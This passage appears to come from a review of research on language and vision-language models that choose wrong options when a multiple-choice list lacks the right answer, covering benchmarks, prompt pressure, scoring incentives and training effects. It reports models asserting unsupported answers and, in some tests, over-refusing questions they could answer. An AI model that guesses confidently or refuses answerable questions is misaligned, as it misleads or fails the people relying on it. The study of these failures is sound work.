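| Can the model express the truth? | Yes, by writing "rainy" | Not with a letter, only by adding its own words |
| What a refusal looks like | "I can't tell from this picture" | "None of the above", or an objection to the list |
| Chance performance | Close to zero, as the model must produce the right word | Zero if only the three letters count, 25% if "none of the above" is a fourth option |
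| How one detects an error | A person or another model reads the reply | A program compares the letter with the answer key |

The two refusals in the table mean different things. "I can't tell" would be wrong for this photograph, so a model that gave that answer more often would not necessarily get better at absent-answer questions.

A model can answer "rainy" to an open-ended question and "sunny" when choosing from a list without changing its assessment of the weather. In the earlier arithmetic, the score for "sunny" stayed the same, and it ranked first only because "rainy" was not an option. GPT-4o did much the same when it described a relationship as predatory and then chose "competitive".

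Models can also do worse without a list of options, probably more often in specialist subjects. For example, they classified the agricultural images of Ranario and colleagues less accurately without a list. A wrong pick from a list that lacks the right answer therefore doesn't prove that the model could have named that answer by itself.

Saadat, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *VisionTrap*, directly compared multiple-choice and open-ended questions. They collected 300 pictures of impossible scenes, hybrids of animals and objects, and fictional figures, and wrote five questions for each. One question was what a robotic horse consumes to keep its machinery running. The models received every question twice, once with four wrong options and once without options. Both times, the prompt told them to return the number 5 if their answer was something like "unknown" or "impossible to answer".

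All four models declined far more often without options. On the fictional figures, GPT-4.1 declined 14% of questions with options and 79% without, GPT-4o 57% and 89%, and the small model LLaVA-7B 0% and 95%.

The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is not. The prompt without options still told the model to write just "the option number", and 5 was the only number given. LLaVA also declined 97% of 1,000 ordinary questions that had answers, so its 95% is not evidence that it recognized when a question had no answer. Some of the questions are also debatable, such as one about how Zeus generates electricity, for which an answer from Greek myth seems fair. Free text also doesn't reliably help while the list stays in the prompt, since Wang and colleagues got mixed results with written rejections for videos.

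The chance level of a multiple-choice question can understate how well a model can score without using the image. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes a question about the volume of a shape, asked openly and then with five options in order of size. The correct volume was always the third option. Adding the options raised accuracy by 39 points on average, and from 35% to 78% for Gemma-4-31B. Without any images, Gemma scored 100% by always choosing the third option, although nominal chance was 20%. A good score on such a list is therefore weak evidence that a model can interpret images. This also complicates tests that remove the correct answer, because a model that chose the right option by its position never identified the answer and has no basis for detecting that it is missing.

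### Questions the picture cannot answer

The largest open-ended test of refusal is by Zhu, Duan and colleagues, in *MoHoBench*, which appeared at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They put 12,158 questions about 2,334 pictures to 28 VLMs. A photograph of elephants near water illustrates the four types:

- 3,122 questions need outside knowledge, such as why the elephants are gathering there.
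- 2,623 contain a false premise, such as how the elephants keep warm in the snowy tundra.
- 3,983 are subjective or philosophical, such as whether the photograph evokes the interconnectedness of all living beings.
- 2,430 are vague, such as the colour of "the thing" behind them.

The models declined 21.3% of the questions on average, ranging from 7.4% for QVQ-72B-Preview to 55.3% for Llama-3.2-90B. Those two models are fairly close in size, and across the non-OpenAI models, size correlated only weakly with refusal (0.46).

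The models did not necessarily hallucinate on the other 78.7%. Zhu and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer, so the test excludes most of the easy refusals by design. A third of the questions are subjective, and most models declined fewer than 5% of those, but a model that finds interconnectedness in a picture of elephants has not misdescribed the picture. The researchers also distinguish honesty, which they measure by refusals, from hallucination, which concerns the accuracy of what a model generates.

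The false-premise questions are the closest to a faulty option list, because the picture contradicts them. They were also the easiest for models to decline. In a sample of 1,000 questions, five open models declined an average of 67% of the false-premise questions and 30% of those that needed outside knowledge. This result may not carry over to lists with close distractors. A false premise such as snow around elephants is easy to dismiss, as is a wheat disease listed as an option for a tomato leaf, and the model has only one claim to check.

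Zhu and colleagues also added random noise to the pictures, which made the five models decline to answer less often, in one case by 8.4 percentage points. They suggest that a model can still pick out partial patterns in a noisy picture, which gives a false impression that it understands the scene. In Wang and Nalisnick's ten-class test, models declined more often as the noise increased, but the prompt included "unknown" as a possible answer. The effect of a degraded picture on refusal evidently depends on the prompt, so we can't assume that a result from one format holds in the other.

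Open-ended answers are harder to grade than choices from a list. Another language model, o3-mini, classified whether each reply was a refusal, including indirect refusals in which the model calls the question complex but never commits to an answer. Its classifications and the other automatic scores agreed with human judgements 91% of the time. Tong and colleagues criticise this kind of judging as hard to reproduce and open to the judge's bias, which is one reason they built HumbleBench from multiple-choice questions.

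### Prompts that press for an answer

The unreadable clock belongs to a set of 800 synthetic images that Jiang and colleagues made to measure the effect of pressure. In 600 of them, the model has to read a name or a time that is illegible, blank or otherwise impossible to determine. The other 200 lack an object that the scene suggests, such as a speaker's microphone. Jiang and colleagues tested nine open models on every image, using five prompts of increasing force. For a name badge, the mildest prompt asked whether the name was clearly visible, yes or no. The strongest ordered the model to provide the name "without refusal, explanation, or deviation".

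More pressure in the prompt doesn't always produce more hallucination. From the mildest prompt to the strongest, the share of replies that asserted something unsupported rose from 23% to 42% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 21% to 38% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 39% to 64% for DeepSeek-VL-7B. InternVL2.5-8B stayed at about 14% at every level. Gemma-4-E4B hallucinated most at the middle level and almost never under the strongest prompt.

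The prompts differ in task as well as tone, although Jiang and colleagues describe tone as the only change. The mildest badge prompt is a yes-or-no question about visibility, while the others request a transcription. For missing objects, the fourth prompt tells the model to "err on the side of PRESENT" when uncertain, and the fifth tells it to answer "present" unless it is completely certain that the object is absent. A model that reports a microphone under these new decision rules may simply be following them. An automated check confirmed only 717 of the 800 images as meeting their design, so a few of the "missing" objects may be visible.

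The differences between tasks are more useful here than the overall rates, which don't carry over to closed lists because inventing a name is a different act from accepting a listed one. Several models almost never claimed that a missing object was present, whatever the prompt, yet readily invented names and times. The object prompts always allow the answer "absent", whereas most of the reading prompts ask for a value and mention no alternative. Khayatan and colleagues' models also did much better with a yes-or-no question than with one about a logo. Both results fit the evidence from closed lists, where a model is more likely to reject the options when rejection is a permitted answer.

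### Missing and misleading evidence

Some open-ended systems give the VLM passages or images retrieved from a database to help it answer. Moratelli, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested 20 models, mostly from 2025, in this setting on 2,775 questions. Their benchmark, VLM-DeflectionBench, keeps only questions that four strong open models all answered wrongly without extra evidence. The tested models received either no evidence beyond the question and any accompanying image, only the right evidence, the right evidence mixed with distractors, or only distractors. The prompt told them to rely on the evidence and recommended declining if unsure.

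With only distractors, declining is nearly always the right response. With only the right evidence, it is a close relative of a false rejection. The $d'$ formula can therefore combine the two rates, as it did for HumbleBench:

| Model | Correct, right evidence | Declines, right evidence | Declines, only distractors | Wrong, only distractors | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Opus-4 | 49.1% | 41.7% | 88.3% | 11.1% | 1.4 |
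| GPT-5 | 73.1% | 14.3% | 61.2% | 34.7% | 1.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 59.8% | 26.3% | 76.1% | 22.2% | 1.3 |
| InternVL3-38B | 64.2% | 13.2% | 55.2% | 42.3% | 1.2 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 42.6% | 47.1% | 83.8% | 15.6% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 61.0% | 5.1% | 13.7% | 83.9% | 0.5 |

Claude-Opus-4 and GPT-5 distinguish good evidence from bad about equally well, but Claude-Opus-4 declines more readily. This makes it look far more reliable on the distractor results alone, but it also declined 42% of the questions for which it had the right evidence. The same problem applies to closed lists, where rejection rates are just as hard to interpret without false rejections.

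GPT-5 was apparently less cautious with no evidence than with bad evidence. With no evidence, it declined 1.5% of the questions and gave wrong answers to 74.8%, while Claude-Opus-4 declined 65%.

Stricter instructions increased refusals, but the loss of accuracy varied widely between models. When the evidence contained only distractors, Mistral-Small-3.1 declined 58% of the questions with no instruction about refusing and 98% when instructed to refuse unless the evidence fully supported an answer. When good and bad evidence were mixed, the same change cut its accuracy from 58% to 9%. For Ovis2-16B, refusals rose from 6% to 62%, and accuracy fell only from 58% to 51%.

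This test resembles a list of options more than the other two open-ended tests do, because its misleading passages, or distractors, put false content in front of the model. Moratelli and colleagues count every wrong answer as a hallucination, but acknowledge that when the evidence is mixed, the model is sometimes selecting a distractor instead. As the number of distractors rose from one to ten, Ovis2-16B's wrong answers increased from 36.5% to 57.6%, as one would expect with a longer option list, even though the correct evidence was always present.

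Text distractors were especially disruptive when the correct evidence was an image. Keye-1.5-8B answered 9.4% of such questions correctly with image distractors and 0.9% with text distractors. The researchers interpret this as a bias towards language over vision, which would matter for option lists because they are also text. But with text distractors the model declined to answer 83% of the questions and answered only 16% wrongly, so it seldom adopted what the text claimed.

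The comparison is limited mainly because VLM-DeflectionBench questions require a fact that the model lacks and the picture doesn't show. In the rain question, the model has all the evidence it needs, but none of the options is correct. A high refusal rate in VLM-DeflectionBench is therefore weak evidence that a model would reject a list with no correct option.

### Is a forced pick a hallucination?

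Tong and colleagues count any choice from a list with no correct answer as a hallucination. This follows from the usual definition if selecting an option means asserting it. In the first version of their paper, Miyai and colleagues likewise called the detection of unsolvable problems "a specific issue within hallucination". They compared the model to a student whose history exam asks where an artifact came from but shows a picture of the cartoon character Pikachu. The student raises a hand and tells the teacher that something is wrong.

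One objection is that the student has a teacher to talk to. A student with a machine-read answer sheet can only fill in one of the boxes or leave them all blank. Similarly, a model that must reply with one letter may be giving the best available option. Its "C" would then mean that "snowy" is the closest of the three options to rain, which is arguably true. On this view, the model makes no false claim about the photograph, and the fault lies with the request.

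The version that Miyai and colleagues published in 2025 instead uses the term "robust understanding" in its title and abstract, and the abstract doesn't mention hallucination. It treats the ability to withhold an answer as a check on whether the model really understands the right one. That description works whether or not the error counts as hallucination, since a model that picks "snowy" has failed the check even if it was only following instructions.

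Two versions of the rain prompt help to decide between the positions. The objection is strong for the first version, which lists the three options and requires a single letter, because "C" could mean either "it is snowing" or "snow is the closest". The second version, like MM-UPD's Instruction setting, also tells the model to answer "none of the above" if every option is wrong. A model that still answers "C" implies that at least one option is correct, which is false. It may have misread the picture or accepted a near match, but the instruction did not force it to choose one of the three options.

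The distinction considerably changes how many failures count as hallucinations. In the video study by Wang and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-Pro failed to reject nearly all of the faulty lists when the prompt required a letter, but only about two in five when "none of the above" was available. Failures with that option available are hallucinations under the broad definition, because the model could have rejected the list. Whether the other failures also count depends on how one interprets an answer given when the prompt requires a letter. The broad label is easier to defend for HumbleBench and the agricultural test, since both offer "none of the above" in every question.

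A model told to answer an open question "without refusal" is also following instructions when it invents a name. Few people would hesitate to call that name a hallucination, though, because the model made it up and presented it as something it had read. Choosing a letter from a list of options adds no invented detail, so it is easier to defend as obedience.

If the model explains its choice, the explanation can show whether it hallucinated, even if the prompt demanded a letter. For a picture of rain, "It is raining, but snow is the closest option" contains no false statement about the picture, while "Snowflakes are falling on the street" is a hallucination because it describes something that isn't there.

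## The same failure in text-only language models, and why training rewards guessing

If a text-only language model picks a wrong option when the right one is missing, poor vision can't be the reason. Every VLM contains a language model, so testing language models on text alone gives some idea of how much of the failure comes from the language side. These tests can also use questions with undisputed answers, such as simple sums, which avoids most arguments about what an image shows.

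### Sums with two wrong answers

In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave language models simple addition problems with two wrong options, such as 0 + 0 with the options 1 and 4. They instructed the models to respond "solely with A or B". They used a plain version of the prompt that added nothing, a version that warned that the answer might not be among the options, and a strict version with an instruction to pick an option even if both were wrong. A model passed if it objected to the options or gave the correct sum. The plain version tests whether a model detects the problem without a warning, although the instruction to answer only A or B discourages this.

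GPT-4o always chose the correct sum when it was one of the two options. When both were wrong, it never objected in the plain version and objected only 0.9% of the time after the warning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, objected 0.1% of the time in the plain version and 99% of the time with the warning. Neither model had trouble with the arithmetic, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could evidently tell that both options were wrong but needed to be told it could say so.

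For four models, the researchers replaced the wrong numbers with random nouns such as "chair" and "apple". GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked a noun every time, so they can't have been settling for a near match. Llama 3.1-405B and Qwen2-Math-7B always refused to choose.

In a small test with 50 questions, however, GPT-4o refused 88% of them in the plain version, despite the same kind of instruction to reply with a letter. All the options were unsafe or blatantly wrong, such as mixing bleach with ammonia as a cleaning tip. GPT-4o presumably broke the format because its developers had trained it to refuse dangerous requests, while they had probably not trained it to refuse arithmetic questions with no correct option.

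The most cited result concerns the stages of training. Developers first train a model to predict text, which gives a base model. They then tune it on example requests and replies (instruction tuning), and usually train it further on judgements of which replies people prefer. Góral and colleagues compared versions of the same models on the plain sums. The figures are the percentages of faulty lists that each version rejected:

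| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned only | Also trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 99 | not tested | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80 | not tested | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41 | not tested | 0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 92 | 12 | 100 |

For all four models, the first tuned version in the table rejected far fewer faulty lists than the base version. Góral and colleagues conclude that training meant to make models helpful can impair their judgement. But DeepSeekMath recovered completely with further training, so tuning doesn't have to cause the problem. The base version of Qwen2.5-14B did no better than the tuned one on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

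The base models' scores may also overstate their judgement. A base model has had no training in following instructions, so it may ignore "solely with A or B" and just complete the sum. That is useful when both options are wrong, but it counts as a pass whether or not the model used good judgement.

Exact wording also mattered a great deal. Llama 3.1-405B rejected 42.5% of the faulty lists in the plain version and 91.5% in the strict version, which told it to choose an option. Across six wordings of the request for a letter, it averaged 80% on one set of sums. Larger models mostly did better, but in the plain version Llama 3.1-70B rejected 60% of the lists, more than the 405B model.

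People make the same mistake, though inconsistent figures in the study by Góral and colleagues make it hard to tell how often. They gave 50 volunteers 27 ordinary questions and three with no correct option. The volunteers caught 2.02 of the three on average, and 14 caught none. For the average to be that high, the other 36 must have caught nearly all of theirs, so at most 21 of the 50 can have missed any. But they also report that over 80% struggled with these questions.

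The researchers suspect that human errors of this kind get into the training data. They checked 50 factual examples from a public dataset of human preferences and found that more than 40% of the preferred replies were wrong. This makes the idea plausible, but they did not train a model on corrected data to see whether it would reject more faulty lists.

### Choosing the least incorrect option

A model can reject a wrong answer to an arithmetic question by calculating the right one. Many exam questions can't be checked this way, because their wrong options are partly true or sound reasonable. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested how much a correct choice on such questions shows about what a model knows. They used MMLU and a set of medical exam questions, and for each model kept only the questions it answered correctly in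 every order of the options. This removed most lucky guesses and most answers that depended on the position of the options.

The researchers then presented each option separately and asked whether it was correct. On the MMLU questions, GPT-4o accepted 95% of the right answers but rejected only 73% of the wrong ones. Llama 3 70B accepted 97% of the right answers but rejected only 42% of the wrong ones, so it accepted most of the wrong answers to questions it had just answered correctly with the options in every order. Wang, Zhao and colleagues infer that a model may choose an option because it seems better than the others, without treating the others as false.

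Part of this could be a general tendency to say yes. A model that agrees with most statements would accept wrong options shown one at a time even if it was good at judging them. The researchers' confidence measurements don't settle whether this happened. Four open models were 84% to 99% as confident in the most convincing wrong option as in the right one, but the researchers computed the wrong-option figure only from cases where the model had already accepted a wrong option.

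The results with missing answers are harder to dismiss. When "none of the above" replaced the correct option on the MMLU questions, GPT-4o chose it 60% of the time and Llama 3 70B 23%. In another run, a meaningless string replaced the correct option and the prompt allowed the reply "no answer". GPT-4o gave that reply about 60% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 33%. So GPT-4o picked a wrong option about two times in five, even though it was allowed to reject every option and could answer the same questions with the original options in any order. These text-only tests show the same gap between ranking and judging that appeared with similar birds.

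Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 28 models in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, the largest such comparison. They used GPT-4o to select MMLU questions for which "none of the above" makes sense. This excluded, for example, questions whose options form a natural sequence, because if "fetus" is removed from a list of developmental stages, "embryo" becomes a fair second choice. The selection is imperfect, since GPT-4o and human checkers agreed on only 72% of a sample. The models reasoned in writing before answering.

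Average accuracy was 73.8% on the original questions and 35.0% when "none of the above" replaced the right answer. DeepSeek-V3 did best, falling from 90.8% to 65.7%, while Claude 3 Haiku fell from 80.2% to 20.6%. Tam and colleagues also ran a control that many image studies leave out, in which "none of the above" replaced a wrong option instead. Average accuracy was then 67.4%. Since the right answer was still listed, most of the 6.4-point drop must come from models wrongly choosing "none of the above".

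The drop depended heavily on the subject, at 18% for college mathematics and 66% for business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model solving a mathematics problem works out the answer first and then looks for it on the list, while in ethics it has to weigh the options against each other. This explanation fits the experiment in which some VLMs rejected far more faulty lists after describing the image in words, since the description, like a worked-out answer, is something the model has produced itself and can compare the options with.

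Students also do worse when "none of the above" is the right answer. Tam and colleagues cite a classroom study in which the average score fell from 61% to 42%, about half as many percentage points as the models lost. The pattern is similar, but the students answered different questions, so we can't conclude that they handle missing answers better than the models do.

### Mathematics questions that the models could reliably solve

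In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (October 2026), the most recent and most careful of these experiments, Kim and Jung removed the correct option from mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with ten options per question. They started with 1,237 questions and excluded 119, leaving 1,118. The answer key was doubtful in 47 of the excluded questions, and another option might also have been right in the other 72. For example, one question asked for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots. The key gave 1:04, but 15:60 was also an option, so a model that chose it after the deletion would have been correct.

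The prompt stated a scoring rule of 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for replying "ABSTAIN". No model could earn the 4 points because the correct option had been removed, but leaving them out of the rule would have revealed this. The main version of the prompt added, "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN." The models reasoned in writing before answering, and Kim and Jung ran everything three times.

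They then singled out the questions that a model had answered correctly in all three runs of the original test. A blind guesser would get the same ten-option question right three times about once in a thousand attempts, so these are questions that the model could reliably solve. (Two of the models ran at a setting that makes repeated answers nearly identical, so for them a lucky guess could survive.) The figures are percentages:

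| Model | Standard accuracy | Picks a wrong option, all questions | Picks a wrong option, reliably solved questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3 | 11.6 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5 | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7 | 20.7 | 19.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 96.5 | 16.2 | 13.6 |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 96.2 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3 | 31.0 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4 | 11.0 | 8.6 |
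| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1 | 52.2 | 45.5 |

The last two columns are close, so missing knowledge explains little of the failure here. Claude Sonnet 5 picked a wrong option on nearly a fifth of the questions it could reliably solve, even though the prompt included exact instructions for what to do if no option was correct. The low figure for Qwen3-8B is less certain because about 23% of its replies were incomplete or unusable and were excluded.

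Two of GPT-5-mini's replies show how a model can choose a wrong answer after doing the mathematics correctly. In one, it calculated the sum of an infinite series as about 1.58198, noted that the closest choice was 1.618 and selected that. In the other, it worked out that the answer was 3 and wrote that 3 was not among the choices. It then cited a related problem whose answer is 6, concluded that 6 must be the intended answer and chose it, treating the question as wrong rather than the list of choices.

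Changing the penalty hardly mattered. With −0.5, −1 or −2 for a wrong answer, the share of wrong picks on reliably solved questions moved by no more than 1.5 points for any model. The instruction mattered much more. Kim and Jung compared three versions, all with the same scoring rule. One gave only the rule and told the model to maximise its expected score, one added that it should abstain if unsure, and the main one mentioned that no choice might be correct. The percentages of wrong picks on reliably solved questions were:

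| Model | Scoring rule only | Abstain if unsure | Abstain if no choice is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 31.2 | 32.5 | 9.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 21.7 | 22.8 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.4 | 20.8 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1 | 48.2 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7 | 65.0 | 45.5 |

Telling the models to abstain when unsure did little, and it made results slightly or clearly worse for three of the six. This makes sense if a model is already sure. GPT-5-mini showed no doubt that the series came to 1.58198, so it needed a reason to question the list of options instead.

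The study doesn't report false rejections. When the correct option was on the list, the prompt required a choice and didn't offer "ABSTAIN", so some of the improvement from the best instruction could come from models abstaining more often on any list, even one with the correct option. Mathematics is also a favourable subject, for the reason Tam and colleagues give. On 340 MMLU questions from various subjects, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option for 42% of the questions it could reliably solve, compared with 13% in mathematics. The MMLU lists were shorter and the questions were different, so the subject may not explain the whole gap.

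### Why a guess pays

A student who doesn't know an exam answer usually guesses, because a blank earns nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models are always in this position. They attribute hallucination partly to how models learn to predict text and partly to the training and testing that follow.

Producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them, because any model that assigns probabilities to statements can also classify them, by labelling the probable ones valid and the improbable ones invalid. The researchers prove that a well-calibrated model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate as a classifier. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should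 invent at least about 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, the model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

This has little bearing on a missing option, since deleting "rainy" from a list doesn't delete any knowledge from the model. The part about later training is more relevant. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better on average if it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and one gave partial credit.

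A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns $b$ points, a wrong one costs $c$ and abstaining earns 0. (Here $c$ is a penalty, not the chance that the list is complete.) If the model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $pb - (1-p)c$ on average. It beats abstaining when

$$pb > (1-p)c, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

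With no penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, so guessing always improves the expected score. Under Kim and Jung's rule of +4 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the threshold is 20%. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing the threshold first and stating it in the prompt. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a threshold of $t$ requires a penalty of $t/(1-t)$, so a threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9 points.

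When a list may be incomplete, $p$ has to include the chance $q$ that the list contains the right answer. On the faulty rain list, where "sunny" had 67%, $p$ is $0.67q$, so under +4/−1 the model should answer only if $q$ is above 30%. The earlier estimate of $q$ was 7%, so the model should abstain. A model that treats the list as complete sets $q$ to 1 and answers.

The threshold also makes the weak effect of Kim and Jung's penalties less surprising. Penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 set the threshold at 11%, 20% and 33%, so a rational model would change its reply only if its confidence in the best remaining option fell between 11% and 33%. It should abstain at all three penalties if it is certain that the remaining options are wrong, and answer at all three if it is certain that the list is complete. The experiment therefore doesn't show that models ignore penalties in general.

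A wider range of thresholds does have an effect. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a later version of their argument in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They put 4,326 short factual questions to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with prompts that stated thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At 75% and 90% their total scores were negative, so always abstaining would have scored higher.

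### Training on lists that are always complete

The argument so far is about abstaining. Rejecting a list of options is different because "none of the above" can be the correct answer to a factual question, while "I don't know" never is. If a test includes lists that omit the correct answer and gives credit for rejecting them, right-or-wrong scoring doesn't favour guessing, and the model should give whichever reply is most likely to be correct.

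The problem arises when every list of options in the training set contains the correct answer. Suppose a model learns by trying replies to four-option questions and receiving a reward for correct ones. Picking an option earns a reward a quarter of the time if the model guesses at random and every time if it knows the answer, while rejecting the list never earns one. Training therefore makes rejection less likely each time the model tries it, and the model may eventually stop trying it. This happens regardless of how well the model understands the questions, so it could become excellent at the subject without ever learning to check whether the answer is on the list.

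Penalizing wrong answers wouldn't fix this on its own. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, a blind guess among four options loses half a point on average, so the model would learn to abstain on questions that are hard for it. On easy questions, the correct answer would still always be among the options. The model would therefore learn to express doubt about its knowledge but not about the options, which is the wrong training for a question like the infinite series.

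Tam and colleagues tested this almost directly. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on ordinary questions and another on a mixture in which "none of the above" sometimes replaced the right answer and sometimes a wrong one. When "none of the above" was correct, the first copy chose it 28.5% of the time and the second 49.5%. A third copy, which also learned from examples of wrong replies, reached 57.7%. All three copies scored about 63% on ordinary questions.

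So the contents of the training set do matter, but when "none of the above" was only a distractor, accuracy fell from 64.1% to about 55% for both copies trained on the mixture. Some of the gain comes from these copies having become more likely to choose that option whether or not it was correct. The researchers point out that the first copy benefited from avoiding "none of the above" altogether, which left it with three options instead of four.

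GPT-4 provides some further evidence about reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's comparison of the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions before and after that stage. The probabilities it gave to A, B, C and D matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning, but matched less well afterwards. Even perfect calibration on these questions would depend on one of the options being right, and it wouldn't teach a model what to do when none is.

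### How far the argument goes

Benchmark scores are not training rewards. Developers don't normally train a model on the benchmark itself, and much of the later training uses human preferences, which can favour an honest "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the scores still shape the model indirectly, because developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by benchmark results. That argument about incentives is reasonable, but they didn't measure the effect. Their experiment compared two ways of prompting finished models. Nobody in these studies trained the same large model under two scoring rules and counted the falsehoods. The small Llama experiment comes nearest, but it varied the questions rather than the scoring.

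The DeepSeekMath version with the most training rejected every faulty list. If later training always rewarded picking an option, that version should have done worst. Perhaps its training rewarded working out the answer instead of choosing from a list, but Góral and colleagues don't establish the reason.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper for general readers, argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. This responds to the objection that more capable models will solve the problem by always being right, leaving them no need to guess. When the correct answer has been removed from the options, for example, no amount of knowledge lets a model choose correctly. OpenAI also rejects the view that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can always abstain.

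A practical difficulty, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper, is that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model that behaves well when the prompt states the penalty for an error may go back to guessing when it doesn't. In their experiment, with a penalty of 1 point per error, stating the scoring rule in the prompt raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

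### How often current models guess

The incentives are similar for every developer, but current models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall, without images, in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The firm defines a model's hallucination rate as its wrong answers divided by all its responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% therefore means that a model gives a wrong answer to half of the questions it fails to answer correctly, not that half of all its answers are wrong.

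Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The current results page lists 4% for Carbon at medium effort, so the rate may depend on the effort setting as well as the model, although the firm also removed some easy questions from the test in October.

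A model with a high rate can still have a high overall score. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test at maximum effort, answering 79% of questions correctly, with a net score of 67. The test gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining (Artificial Analysis, 2025), so the model must have answered about 12% of questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right, so its lead comes from more correct answers rather than less guessing. Under this scoring rule, answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct.

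A model doesn't need to be large or knowledgeable to get a low rate, either. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has the third-lowest rate on the page, at 8%. A model can get a low rate by declining to answer almost every question.

*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026) gave 57 text models 200 invented names of bacterial species and asked which knowledge group each belonged to, with "NA" allowed for unknown species. This falls between a knowledge test and a faulty list. The models rejected 66% of the names and assigned a group to 33.6%. The error rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano, one of the smallest models in its family, to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. As with AA-Omniscience, the spread suggests that developers can do a lot to control guessing, regardless of what benchmarks reward.

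### Where the parallel with images holds and where it breaks

In all these cases, the model gives an answer that nothing supports and writes it as fluently as a correct one. Models also respond to missing answers in similar ways with and without images. They reject more lists that lack the correct answer when the prompt allows it, and fewer when the wrong options are plausible. A model that picks the right option when it is listed will often pick a wrong one when it isn't.

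Guessing an unknown fact, such as an obscure birthday, is a weaker parallel because the model doesn't know the answer. In the rain photograph question, the correct answer is missing from the list. A model can know the correct answer and still choose from a list that omits it, as GPT-5-mini did when it calculated the series correctly and then chose 1.618. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% therefore don't predict how either model would handle a list with no correct answer, with or without a picture.

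Images add a source of error that the text tests lack. Like a text model, a VLM can recall a fact incorrectly or miscalculate, but it also has to extract part of the question from the image and can misread it.

The gap between GPT-5's scores on text and image questions does not measure this extra error, because the questions also differ in other ways. GPT-5 abstained on 88% of the faulty mathematics lists, but it chose "none of the above" for only 38% of the HumbleBench questions where that was right. GPT-5-mini's abstention rate fell from 86% on mathematics to 54% on mixed exam subjects, even though neither set had images. Much of GPT-5's 50-point gap could also come from the questions, because a calculated number is easier to check against a list than a judgement about what a photograph shows. Separating the effect of the images from that of the questions would require testing the same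 questions twice, once with the photograph and once with an accurate description in its place.

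## What reduces the failure and what it costs

The cheapest remedy is a change to the prompt, which needs no training and hardly lengthens the reply. Miyai and colleagues tried two versions on MM-UPD, an added "None of the above" option and an instruction to give that answer when every option is wrong. Neither version is better for every model. In the first round of tests, from early 2024, dual accuracy on absent answers was, in percent:

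| Model | No hint | Added option | Added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM-17B | 0.5 | 39.3 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.6 | 38.8 | 37.1 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 17.8 | 17.2 | 25.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 18.3 | 18.2 | 38.8 |

CogVLM scored 3.8% because it followed the instruction far too often, answering "None of the above" to most of the ordinary questions as well. Its successor, CogVLM2, scored 44.5% with the same wording, so a prompt that fails with one version of a model can work much better with the next.

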